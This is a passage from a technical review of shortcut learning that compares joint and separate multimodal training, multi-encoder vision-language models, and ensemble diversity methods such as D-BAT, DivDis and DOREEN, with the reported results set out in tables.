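One dataset contained a deliberate shortcut. Each example paired a grey picture of a handwritten digit with a coloured one, and the colour was strongly correlated with the digit in training but not in testing.

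| Predictor | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Coloured picture alone | 41% |
| Grey picture alone | 99.1% |
| Joint network | 45.3% |
| Joint network with balanced training | 91.0% |

Balanced training gives the neglected channel extra updates whenever the other gets too far ahead. The grey branch of the balanced network was 99.2% accurate by itself, so the remaining errors came from averaging its output with the coloured branch's. As with Jain and colleagues' tinted pictures, training a good predictor was not enough, because the combined prediction still relied partly on the shortcut.

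### Averaging separate networks

Du, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, compared joint training with late fusion on three datasets. VGG-Sound has videos of 309 kinds of sound, with the frames and soundtrack as channels. UCF101 has videos of 101 human actions, with frames and optical flow as channels. ModelNet40 has 3D objects, with front and back views as channels. For the last column of the table, the researchers trained the encoders separately, then trained one linear classifier on both encoders' features.

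| Dataset | Joint training | Separate networks, averaged | Separate encoders, shared linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Sound | 49.5% | 46.1% | 51.0% |
| Kinetics | 74.3% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| UCF101 | 82.3% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| ModelNet40 | 90.1% | 91.9% | 91.7% |

Averaging clearly performed best on UCF101, where each channel is strong by itself (77% for frames and 75% for flow). Joint training weakened the flow encoder, which reached only 48% in a linear probe, compared with 75% when trained alone.

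On VGG-Sound, averaging the outputs of separately trained networks was less accurate than joint training. But the shared linear classifier beat both, so the separately trained encoders had captured most of what the joint network learned. Averaging probably did worse because it gives the frames network, with 23% accuracy, the same weight as the sound network, with 45%.

On UCF101, training on both channels together kept the shared classifier from making full use of flow, even though only a single linear layer was still being trained. When Du and colleagues split the classifier into its two halves, the flow half scored 53%, while the same encoder with its original classifier scored 75%.

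More recent comparisons mostly favour separate training. *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization* (2026) reports results for an ensemble of single-channel networks on CREMA-D, a set of clips of actors expressing emotions. The voice network scored 62.9%, the face network 74.9% and their ensemble 82.1%. Ordinary joint training generally did worse than the alternatives across the paper's five datasets. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) varied how unequal the two channels were in synthetic data. Ensembles of single-channel networks beat the joint network at every level of inequality. But when the channels were extremely unequal, an ensemble that used only the stronger channel did best, because including the weaker one lowered accuracy.

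### Features that exist only between channels

Late fusion cannot learn a feature that depends on how two channels relate. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a speaker in a video is sarcastic. The picture shows a smile or a frown, the words are praise or an insult, and the speaker is sarcastic exactly when the expression and the words don't match. All four combinations are equally common.

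| Face (x₁) | Words (x₂) | Sarcastic? |
|---|---|---|
| Smile (1) | Praise (1) | No |
| Smile (1) | Insult (0) | Yes |
| Frown (0) | Praise (1) | Yes |
| Frown (0) | Insult (0) | No |

This is the exclusive-or function. Half of the smiling speakers are sarcastic, and so are half of the frowning ones, so the best picture network outputs 50% for everyone. The same is true of the word network. The two channels together carry one bit of information about the label, but neither carries any alone. No rule for merging the two outputs can help, because both are constant.

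A joint network can learn the rule, which in numbers is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, but only if its channels meet before a nonlinear layer. Suppose instead that the network adds a score from each channel, s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂), and answers "sarcastic" when the sum is positive. The two sarcastic cases require

s₁(1) + s₂(0) > 0 and s₁(0) + s₂(1) > 0,

and the two sincere cases require

s₁(1) + s₂(1) < 0 and s₁(0) + s₂(0) < 0.

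Adding up each line gives the same four terms, and their total cannot be both positive and negative.

Adding a nonlinear layer after separate training may also be too late. Detecting smiles did not reduce the picture network's loss, so its representation may not retain information about them.

Du and colleagues built data of this type. Each channel contained one of two hidden vectors, and the label depended on whether the vectors pointed in similar or opposite directions. Networks trained on one channel scored 51.4% and 51.8%, while a network trained on both scored 92%. Visual question answering is a similar real task, because the right answer for a photograph changes with the question. A network given only the photograph therefore has little information about the answer.

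It is harder to tell how much these features matter in ordinary video. Du and colleagues point to ten Kinetics classes, which they picked because joint training did well on them. The sound network scored 1% on these classes, the frames network 46%, an average of their predictions 46%, and the joint network 55%. Du and colleagues attribute such gains to "paired features", which only joint training can learn. But a joint network's accuracy can exceed the sum of its channels' accuracies without an exclusive-or. If the picture narrows the animal down to a dog or a wolf, and the sound to a wolf or a coyote, adding the two scores identifies the wolf. Separately trained networks can supply that kind of evidence. Du and colleagues' standard joint network also adds its channels' scores in a linear last layer, so it could not have learned the sarcasm rule.

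They propose a compromise for tasks that need both kinds of feature. They first train a network on each channel, then a joint network with a penalty that keeps each encoder's features close to those of its single-channel counterpart. This reached 53.5% on VGG-Sound, four points above ordinary joint training. Most of the gain came from the better encoders. When they trained the encoders separately with a similar penalty and added only a linear classifier, they still reached 53.0%.

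The strongest recent evidence for training channels together comes from *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), which trained models on a trillion tokens of language, image understanding and image generation, either all at once or one type at a time in three stages. Training on everything at once did better on visual tasks than any of the six possible orders, even when each stage repeated some earlier data. This is only indirect evidence against late fusion, because a single network went through all three stages and could forget what it had learned, while separate networks cannot overwrite each other.

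### Several vision encoders in one language model

Multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, offer another test. A vision encoder turns the picture into a list of feature vectors, an adapter converts these into input for the language model, and the language model writes the answer. Some developers use several encoders, pretrained separately with different objectives. The language model receives the encoders' features instead of finished answers, so it can still learn how the features relate.

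*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for this. Most open models at the time relied on CLIP, which is trained on captioned pictures. The researchers searched for pairs of pictures that CLIP represented as nearly identical but that DINOv2, which learns from pictures without text, represented as quite different. They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as which way a dog was facing. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so guessing would score 25%. In late 2023, every model they tested except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%, while people answered about 96% of the individual questions correctly.

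They then mixed DINOv2 features into LLaVA, an open model built on CLIP. The last column below gives the model's score for following instructions about pictures.

| Vision features | Pairs correct | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| Half CLIP, half DINOv2, added together | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| One quarter CLIP, three quarters DINOv2, added together | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| DINOv2 only | 13.4% | 68.5 |
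| Both in full, interleaved | 16.7% | 82.8 |

Interleaving, which alternates the two sets of vectors in the language model's input, kept most of the gain without weakening instruction following. It also doubled the number of vectors, but that doesn't explain the gain, because a CLIP-only version with even more vectors scored just 6.0%.

The test favoured DINOv2, however, because the researchers had chosen pairs that DINOv2 could separate and CLIP could not. Even the best LLaVA result was below chance. Interleaving raised the newer LLaVA-1.5's score from 24.7% to 28.0% and made little difference on two broader tests.

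Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give better evidence in *Data or Language Supervision* that the two objectives produce different features. They trained CLIP and DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, with the same architecture on the same images. CLIP represented object categories and written text better, while DINO responded more to colour and style. When each was connected to a language model, CLIP did better on questions that involved reading, and DINO was slightly ahead on questions that depended on visual detail.

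But a language model's mistake doesn't prove that its encoder lacks the feature. In *Sophon* (2026), linear probes read spatial direction, such as left or right, with about 85% accuracy from each of CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP (a relative of CLIP). Adding another encoder may not help with features like this.

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, tested what each encoder contributes to trained models by replacing its output with zeros. They also use a conditional utilisation rate, but define it as the share of the whole model's accuracy that is lost without that encoder. Three of the five encoders in Eagle-X5 contributed little to its accuracy.

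| Encoders kept in Eagle-X5 | Average over all tests | Reading text and charts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.9% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 62.0% |
| 1 | 46.5% | 10.7% |

Removing SigLIP from Cambrian-1, which has four encoders, raised the average score from 63.0% to 65.3%, and the score on questions about visual detail from 56.7% to 65.8%. DeepSeek-VL has only two encoders, and removing either one lowered the average from 59.5% to about 48%.

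Some of these drops may occur because the language model never received zeros in training. A related four-encoder model scored 11% on a text-reading test when the features from three encoders were replaced with zeros, but 66% when they were replaced with their average values. That is nearly its full score, so those three encoders added almost nothing on this test.

Like Wu and colleagues' rate, redundancy in a trained model can have two causes. The extra encoders may provide no new information, or the language model may have learned to use the easiest encoder and make little use of the rest. Removing encoders after training cannot distinguish between these explanations. Training a new model without the strongest encoder would be more informative, because it would show what the others can contribute when the model cannot rely on the strongest one.

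Developers can also get varied features with less computation than running several encoders. *From Perception to Cognition* (2025), a survey, describes methods that train one encoder to imitate several others. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that SigLIP2, SigLIP's successor, adds image-only objectives to its training on captions. *CoME-VL* (2026) still combines SigLIP and DINO features, on the grounds that they complement each other.

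Wang, Mao and colleagues did not test on shifted data, which is the most important test for shortcuts. Zhang and Bottou argue that two sets of features can be interchangeable on familiar data and still differ greatly elsewhere. An encoder that adds nothing on standard tests might be the one that still recognises the cow on the beach. If a developer removed it to save computation, the standard test scores would not show the loss.

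## Can predictors be driven to different features that nobody has listed?

Confining a predictor to outlines, texture or a soundtrack requires someone to name the feature classes in advance, and often nobody can. The developers in the pneumonia example may not have known that a metal token on an X-ray identifies the hospital, so they might not have thought to train a predictor without access to the token.

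Some researchers therefore train several networks on the same labelled data without listing features, and add a term to the loss that penalizes the networks for resembling each other. This approach relies on underspecification, which means that several different predictors fit the training data equally well. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a rule based on grass and a rule based on outlines both have zero training error. Ordinary training finds the simpler rule, which uses grass, and the penalty may lead another network to use the outline.

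This gives up the strict independence of the original proposal, because what one network learns depends on what another has learned. The result also depends on whether researchers measure the difference between networks in their gradients, weights, representations or answers, all of which have been tried.

### Penalising aligned gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, compare classifiers by their input gradients. A classifier's input gradient lists how much its top score would change if each number in the input changed slightly. If the classifier relies on the ground, the entries for the ground are large. For two classifiers g₁ and g₂ and a training example h, the measure of similarity is the dot product

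δ₁₂(h) = ∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h).

The full loss adds this measure over all pairs of classifiers and all training examples:

Σᵢ (classification loss of gᵢ) + λ Σ_(i≠j) Σₖ δᵢⱼ(hₖ),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs no data beyond the ordinary training set.

The reason for using gradients is that they largely determine what a classifier does just outside its training data. Near a training example h₀, its output is approximately

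g(h) ≈ g(h₀) + (h − h₀) · ∇g(h₀).

The classification loss fixes the first term, because every classifier has to label h₀ correctly. The penalty makes the second term differ between classifiers, so their predictions diverge as the input moves away from h₀.

Teney and his co-authors tested this on a harder version of Shah and colleagues' paired pictures. Each picture had four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and a car or truck. Any one block was enough to determine the label. For each test, the researchers randomised three blocks, so only a network that used the remaining block could beat 50%. The table gives the accuracy of the best network in each collection.

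| Networks | Digit | House number | Clothing | Car or truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, differing only in seed | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8, with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32, with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96, with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained with only that block informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

The researchers picked the best network for each block by its test score, which inflates the method's results. But they selected from the 32 ordinary networks in the same way, and those stayed at chance on three of the four blocks. So did networks trained with Pezeshki and colleagues' penalty on large outputs, although that penalty had worked on coloured digits. Each of the method's networks typically did well on only one block.

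The gains on natural photographs were much smaller. One dataset shows people doing things in unfamiliar places, such as climbing ice when the training pictures show climbers on rock. The best of 64 networks scored 67.1% with the penalty and 64.9% without it. Two penalties that act on each network separately, and do not encourage networks to differ, both reached 67.0%. In this experiment, small classifiers were trained on the frozen features of one pretrained network, so they could not use any feature missing from that network.

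### Blocking what earlier networks used

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, starts with the weights. Any layer's weight matrix W is a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

The singular value decomposition splits a layer's weight matrix into parts. Each part responds to one pattern vᵢ in the layer's input and produces a pattern uᵢ in its output, with strength σᵢ. In trained networks, a few strong parts produce most of the layer's output, so Yunis treats them as the features that the network relies on. The method then runs in rounds.

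1. Train a network normally.
2. In every layer, record the input patterns of the three strongest parts.
3. Train a new network from scratch, removing from every update whatever lies along the recorded patterns.
4. Add the new network's strongest patterns to the record and repeat.

Step 3 replaces each update ∇W with ∇W(I − VVᵀ), where the columns of V are the recorded patterns. This prevents the new network from using those patterns. For example, if the record contains the pattern (1, 0), an update of (3, 1) becomes (0, 1).

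Yunis applied this to Shah and colleagues' original pictures, in which networks used the digit and ignored the car or truck from CIFAR-10. The training did not specify that the pictures had two halves. To find out which half a network used, Yunis swapped the digits between the two labels and left the rest of the picture unchanged. In the early rounds, this made the networks wrong on nearly every picture, while swapping the cars and trucks made no difference. In later rounds, swapping the cars and trucks caused errors on more than 70% of pictures, and swapping the digits caused far fewer errors than before.

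The networks turned to the cars and trucks only after many rounds. The strongest patterns in the first network's first layer were digit detectors, and later networks used finer and finer curves of the digits until little of the digit was left to use. The method doesn't treat the digit as a single feature, so blocking one way of recognising a zero leaves many others. Errors on ordinary test pictures also rose from round to round.

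Two variants failed. When Yunis treated each weight matrix as one long list of numbers and blocked directions in that much larger space, the networks kept relying on the digit, probably because a network can easily avoid a few directions among so many. Using Muon, an optimiser that gives weaker directions relatively larger updates, did not help either.

The method then failed on a larger task. Yunis trained ResNet-18 networks on small versions of ImageNet pictures, joined their representations, and trained a linear probe on CIFAR-100, much as Zhang and Bottou had done.

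| Networks | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Several, differing only in seed | 29.8% |
| Several, with earlier patterns blocked | 30.4% |
| Several, with a penalty on similar representations | 35.7% |

Blocking earlier patterns added only 0.6 points to the gain from different seeds. Yunis explains this by saying that two patterns can be at right angles and still do the same job. For example, (3, 1, …, 1) and (3, −1, …, −1), with nine entries after the 3, have a dot product of 9 − 9 = 0, but both respond most strongly to the first input. A network can also learn the same features in a different order, and the next layer can adjust for the new order.

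The penalty in the last row of the table avoids this problem by comparing how two networks group photographs. For a batch of photographs, let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity between photographs i and j in one network's representation, and Lᵢⱼ their similarity in the other's. After centring both representations, the measure, called linear CKA, is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

CKA is 1 when both networks treat the same photographs as alike, even if their features are in a different order. Yunis trained the networks one after another. For each batch, the loss included the CKA between the new network and a randomly chosen earlier one. Accuracy rose from 29.8% to 35.7%, which is a large gain for a method that uses no information about the new task. However, this was the best result among the settings Yunis tried. Like Zhang and Bottou's results, it also provides little evidence about shortcuts,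 because the probe was trained on labelled pictures from the new task.

In language modelling, none of the methods clearly beat training with different random seeds. Yunis trained small transformers on simple stories and measured their loss on Simple English Wikipedia.

| Pressure to differ | Loss |
|---|---|
| None, different seeds only | 7.68 |
| On representations, five versions | 7.69 to 7.72 |
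| On predicted words, three versions | 7.66 to 7.69 |
| More weight on words that earlier models got wrong, two versions | 7.65 to 7.66 |
| More weight on words where earlier models were uncertain, two versions | 7.65 |

The scores varied by 0.01 to 0.05 between runs, so these differences are too small to mean much. The penalty on representations did make them less alike. To check whether the models' behaviour had changed too, Yunis compared the gradients of their prediction loss. The penalty had made these gradients less similar in the image networks but not in the language models. The language models apparently encoded the same predictions in a different way. Yunis suggests that predicting text takes up most of a model's capacity, which leaves little room for a different solution.

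The test may also have been too hard to show a benefit. A loss of 7.68 corresponds to guessing among about 2,200 equally likely words or word pieces, so all of these models predicted the Wikipedia text very badly. The thesis gives no reason to expect success with larger language models, but doesn't rule it out.

### Rich features still need a good last layer

In *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification*, Leng, Chen and colleagues separate the problem into learning many features and then choosing among them. They call a feature informative if a classifier can reach a low training loss using that feature alone. One representation is richer than another if it contains all of the other's informative features and at least one more.

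Their method, DOREEN, trains several networks at the same time. Each has its own classification loss, and a shared term discourages duplicate features both within a network and between networks. It measures duplication with a determinant. For two features with similarity s, the determinant of the table of similarities is

1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s².

For two features, the determinant is 1 when they are unrelated, 0.19 when their similarity is 0.9, and 0 when they are copies. DOREEN rewards a large determinant, computed across all the features of all the networks. The researchers then join the networks' representations, freeze them and train a new classifier on top.

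They tested it on three versions of the coloured digits. In one, colour predicted the label better than shape did; in another, shape predicted it better; and in the third, the colour shortcut was extreme. The new classifier was trained with V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between data sources and so discourages features whose link to the label varies between them.

| Representation | Colour better | Shape better | Extreme shortcut |
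|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 66.0% | 81.2% | 49.0% |
| Random-seed ensemble | 65.4% | 82.5% | 51.5% |
| Teney and colleagues' penalty | 65.3% | 84.0% | 51.9% |
| Penalty within a single network | 68.8% | 85.1% | 55.3% |
| DOREEN | 69.6% | 85.6% | 56.7% |

DOREEN did best in all three columns, but its lead over the penalty within a single network was at most 1.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. Most of its advantage may therefore come from discouraging duplicates inside each network, which does not require several predictors.

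The choice of last layer made a much larger difference. When Leng and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on DOREEN's representation instead of using V-REx, accuracy was 17.7% where colour was the better predictor and 18.6% with the extreme shortcut. The classifier relied on colour even though features for shape were available.

DOREEN has a clearer advantage over methods that find new features by giving more weight to misclassified examples, as Zhang and Bottou did with their tumour images. If a shortcut classifies almost every training example correctly, these methods have almost no errors to reweight. FeAT, one such method, scored 49.7% with the extreme shortcut, about the same as an ordinary network. The differences were smaller on real data. With a last layer trained on additional labelled images in which the shortcut did not hold, DOREEN raised accuracy on tumour images from 95.1%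 to 96.9%.

### Agreeing on the labels and disagreeing elsewhere

Disagreement training requires networks to agree on the labelled data, but its loss rewards them for giving different answers on a separate set of unlabelled data.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train two networks in sequence with a method called D-BAT. The first trains normally. The second has the usual classification loss on the labelled photographs plus α times an agreement loss on the unlabelled ones. With two labels, the agreement loss for a photograph is

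A = −log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to "cow". The expression in brackets is the probability that the networks would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

| First network | Second network | Probability of different answers | Loss A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
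| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | any value | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last row shows that the loss does not influence the second network on photographs where the first is uncertain, so its influence comes from those where the first is confident.

Suppose the first network relies on the ground and the unlabelled photographs include cows on sand. It predicts "camel" for these with 90% confidence, so the second network lowers its loss by predicting "cow". The second network must also correctly label the training photographs, where cows stand on grass and camels on sand, and a rule based on the animals' outlines does both. Pagliardini and his co-authors prove that training reaches this solution in a simplified case with two yes-or-no features that both match the label perfectly in training. The proof requires unlabelled data in which the two features indicate different labels.

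They tested D-BAT on real images and on pictures in which a digit and a second object each determined the training label. The third column shows results when the unlabelled data came from the same distribution as the test data. The fourth shows results when they came from a different one, such as images from another hospital, or pictures of frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks.

| Test | Ordinary network | D-BAT, unlabelled test data | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
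|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, with a digit as the shortcut | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Car or truck, with a digit as the shortcut | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours at a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |

These are the strongest results in this line of work, and the tumour images show that the method can help with a shift that nobody constructed. But the benefit depended on the unlabelled data. Unlabelled pictures of cars and trucks brought a gain of 23 points, while pictures of frogs and cats brought only 8. On photographs of household objects in unfamiliar visual styles, a single D-BAT network was at most 0.7 points better than an ordinary one.

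The figures are for the better of the two networks, so someone still has to find out which one that is. Averaging them instead may not work, because the loss encourages them to disagree. If they give a cow probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5. On the tumour images, the average of the pair still reached 91.9%, so the two networks probably disagreed much less than the loss encourages.

Pagliardini and colleagues also describe how the method can fail. Suppose all the unlabelled photographs come from a different camera, which leaves a faint tint. The second network can then learn to classify untinted photographs by the ground and give the opposite answer for tinted ones, so it would call a cow on grass a camel if the photograph had a tint. This rule fits every training label and disagrees with the first network on every unlabelled photograph, without using the outline. Disagreement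 training leads to a new feature only if that feature is easier to learn than the difference between the two sets of photographs.

### How much disagreement is right?

DivDis, a method that Lee, Yao and Finn developed at about the same time, uses a different measure. It trains several linear classifiers simultaneously on one shared representation. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, write its loss on the unlabelled data as

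D_KL(P₁₂ ‖ P₁ ⊗ P₂) + λ Σᵢ D_KL(Pᵢ ‖ P̂).

D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. P₁₂ gives the frequency of each pair of answers, and P₁ ⊗ P₂ gives the frequencies that would result if the classifiers' answers were unrelated. The first term is therefore the mutual information, which measures how much one classifier's answer reveals about the other's. The second term keeps each classifier's overall mix of answers close to an expected mix P̂, usually that of the training labels. Without it, a classifier could lower the first term to zero by answering "cow" every time.

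Two classifiers whose predictions have zero mutual information can still agree on some photographs. In the table below, each classifier answers "cow" for half of the photographs and is always 90% confident.

| Share of photographs with the same answer | D-BAT loss | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.71 | 0.22 |
| Half | 0.96 | 0 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.22 |

D-BAT favours classifiers that never agree. DivDis instead favours ones that agree half the time, because a classifier that always gives the opposite answer to another is as predictable from it as one that always gives the same answer.

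Whether D-BAT or DivDis is better depends on how often the shortcut gives the right label in the unlabelled data. If the ground indicates the wrong animal in every unlabelled photograph, a predictor based on outlines always disagrees with one based on the ground, as D-BAT requires. If the ground indicates the right animal in half of the photographs, the two predictors agree on that half, as DivDis requires. In that case, D-BAT would push the second network to classify an ordinary cow on grass as a camel.

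Benoit and his co-authors proved this for a simple two-feature problem. When the shortcut was always wrong, DivDis learned a boundary halfway between the shortcut and the correct rule. They then confirmed the pattern on the pictures of digits with cars and trucks. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the unlabelled data moved away from the mix that suited each method, and tuning the strength of the penalty didn't make up for the loss.

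This weakens the claim that disagreement training needs no list of features. To choose between the two losses, a developer has to estimate how often the shortcut is right in the unlabelled photographs, which is hard without knowing what the shortcut is.

Network design mattered almost as much. Benoit and colleagues tried different architectures and pretraining methods on household objects and on a version of Waterbirds in which every training waterbird was on water. Using the second-best choice instead of the best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The best choice differed between datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which choice would be best.

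Another experiment kept the labelled data fixed and changed only the unlabelled pictures. With one set, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2% and a ResNet-18 scored 56.7%. With another set, the ResNet-18 scored 77.0% and the simple network 55.4%. The two designs tend to learn different shortcuts, so the same unlabelled pictures can correct one network's shortcut but not the other's.

The researchers tested whether training more predictors would help, since one of them could find the right feature by elimination. They used the second-best design for each method. The table gives the accuracy of whichever predictor was best on the test data.

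| Method and data | 2 predictors | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT, Waterbirds | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| DivDis, Waterbirds | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| D-BAT, household objects | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| DivDis, household objects | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

The Waterbirds figures are worst-group accuracies. Even with a perfect choice among the predictors, going from two to five never added as much as one point. On the four-block pictures, by contrast, Teney and his co-authors did better with 96 networks than with 8. Those pictures contain four separate and perfectly predictive features, which may be rare in photographs.

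### Generating the unlabelled pictures

Disagreement training helps little when all the unlabelled photographs show cows on grass. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes generating suitable pictures with a diffusion model, a network that produces images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The model learns from the same biased pictures as the classifiers.

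A perfect diffusion model would reproduce the bias, so the method depends on stopping its training at the right time. The researchers measured how many generated pictures combined features in ways not found in the training data, such as a heart in a colour that had only appeared on other shapes. Very early in training, many pictures had new combinations, but they did not yet look like the real ones. After long training, the pictures were accurate but new combinations were rare. In between, the model produced recognisable objects with new combinations of features.

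They then trained ensembles of 100 networks to disagree on 3,000 generated pictures, using five measures of disagreement. For comparison, they used real pictures with mixed features. The table gives the share of networks that relied mainly on the shortcut, with the range over the five measures.

| Data and shortcut | No pressure to differ | Real mixed pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
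| Coloured shapes, colour | 100% | 84% to 99% | 89% to 96% |
| Faces (UTKFace), ethnicity | 100% | 62% to 94% | 77% to 98% |
| Faces (CelebA), pale skin | 100% | 86% to 100% | 91% to 100% |

These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the method is sufficient to remove dependence on shortcuts. At least three quarters of the networks still relied on the shortcut in every case, so a majority vote would rely on it too. On the coloured shapes, average accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell from 100% to between 76% and 92%, so the method made some networks worse without making them rely on shape.

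Using real pictures with mixed features did not work much better on the coloured shapes, so the quality of the generated pictures was probably not the main obstacle. The main obstacle may have been the number of networks. The shapes had three labels, so at least 34 of the 100 networks had to give the same answer for any picture. With so many networks, small differences between them can lower the loss even when most still rely on colour. The generated pictures are a promising substitute for data that are hard to collect, but the experiment would be more informative with two or three networks, the number that D-BAT and DivDis usually train.

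### When the differences cancel out

Training all the networks at once creates a further problem. It might seem best to minimise the loss of their average prediction, since that is what people will use. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, show why this works badly. They define diversity as the difference between the members' average loss and the loss of their average prediction:

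diversity = (average of the members' losses) − (loss of the average prediction).

For squared error, this equals the variance of the members' predictions around their average. Rearranging the definition gives

loss of the average prediction = (average of the members' losses) − diversity.

Minimising the left side therefore rewards diversity automatically. But the members can become more diverse without learning anything different. Suppose the correct value is 1 and two members predict 0.8 and 1.0. If one adds 5 to all its predictions and the other subtracts 5, their predictions move far apart but their average stays the same.

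| | Predictions | Average prediction | Average of the members' losses | Diversity | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 and 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After | 5.8 and −4.0 | 0.9 | 24.02 | 24.01 | 0.01 |

Diversity has increased 2,400-fold, but the combined prediction is exactly as good as before. The paper calls this learner collusion. In real networks, the shifts cancel on the training data but not fully on new data, so the ensemble does worse on test data.

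Jeffares and colleagues compared joint and separate training on ImageNet with eight network designs. Separate training scored higher with all eight, by 4 to 14 points. For example, five ResNet-18 networks scored 68.1% when trained separately and 62.7% when trained jointly. Allen-Zhu and Li had found a similar gap on CIFAR-100. Both comparisons used ordinary test data, so neither directly measures reliance on shortcuts.

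The gradient penalty, DOREEN and D-BAT are less exposed to this collusion because each network also has its own classification loss, which keeps its predictions close to the correct labels. That loss doesn't constrain predictions on unlabelled data, where a high disagreement score may reflect only arbitrary changes of answer. Training the networks in sequence helps, since an earlier network can no longer adjust to a later one. Pagliardini and his co-authors chose sequential training after finding simultaneous training unstable, and Yunis chose it because of the findings on collusion. But a new network can still satisfy the penalty by itself without learning different features, as the language models did.

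### Different need not mean useful

Two predictors can differ without either relying on a single class of features. In the two-weight model from earlier, the output is f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ = 3y stands for the ground and x₂ = y for the outline, so the input gradient is (w₁, w₂). Predictors with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have gradients at right angles, and each uses one feature. But predictors with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) also have gradients at right angles, and each uses both features.

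| Weights | Margin in training | Output for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | −3, "camel" |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1, "cow" |
| (1, 1) | 4 | −2, "camel" |
| (1, −1) | 2 | −4, "camel" |

The last two predictors label all the training photographs correctly and satisfy the gradient condition perfectly. Each uses both the ground and the outline, and each is wrong about the cow on sand. The penalty does not favour the pair that separates the features over this one.

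Teney and colleagues warn that with too few predictors, one may mix reliable and misleading features, while with too many, several may each learn only a fragment of the reliable one. For example, one network might recognise horns and another hooves, and neither would be accurate enough alone. Researchers who filter a predictor's input know what information it could not use, but they have no such guarantee for a predictor that was only trained to differ from another.

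Disagreement between the predictors' answers has a similar gap. For two unlabelled photographs, one of a cow on sand and one of a camel on grass, there are four possible pairs of answers.

| Predictor | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | camel | cow | 0 of 2 |
| B | cow | cow | 1 of 2 |
| C | camel | camel | 1 of 2 |
| D | cow | camel | 2 of 2 |

Predictors A, B and C are very diverse, since no two agree on more than one photograph, but none does better than guessing. Benoit and his co-authors prove more generally that for n photographs, there can be 2n − 1 predictors of which no two agree on more than half of the photographs and none is right on more than half. Diversity alone therefore can't guarantee a useful predictor. The successful experiments also relied on the networks' tendency to learn simple features, which ruled out most of the arbitrary answers.

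That preference also means the second predictor will probably learn the simplest feature left, just as it would if researchers had filtered out the easiest one, and that feature may be another shortcut. The predictors can also learn the features in the wrong order. If the first already relies on the outline, the same loss pushes the second towards the grass.

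## By what rule should the predictions be combined?

Filtered inputs, separate recordings and disagreement training all produce several predictors, whose outputs must be combined into one answer. The rule for combining them matters most when the outputs conflict, as they do when one predictor uses an animal's outline, another uses the ground, and the photograph shows a cow on sand.

### Adding up the evidence

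Suppose K predictors each examine one feature class of a photograph, x₁ to x_K, and each outputs the probability that the animal is a cow. Bayes' rule gives the odds from all the feature classes together:

P(cow | x₁, …, x_K) / P(camel | x₁, …, x_K) = [P(cow) / P(camel)] × [P(x₁, …, x_K | cow) / P(x₁, …, x_K | camel)].

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which is how common cows are relative to camels. The second factor is hard to calculate in general. But if the feature classes are independent given the label, as Blum and Mitchell assumed for co-training, it is the product of one ratio for each feature class.

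The predictors don't output these ratios, but we can recover them. Bayes' rule for a single feature class is

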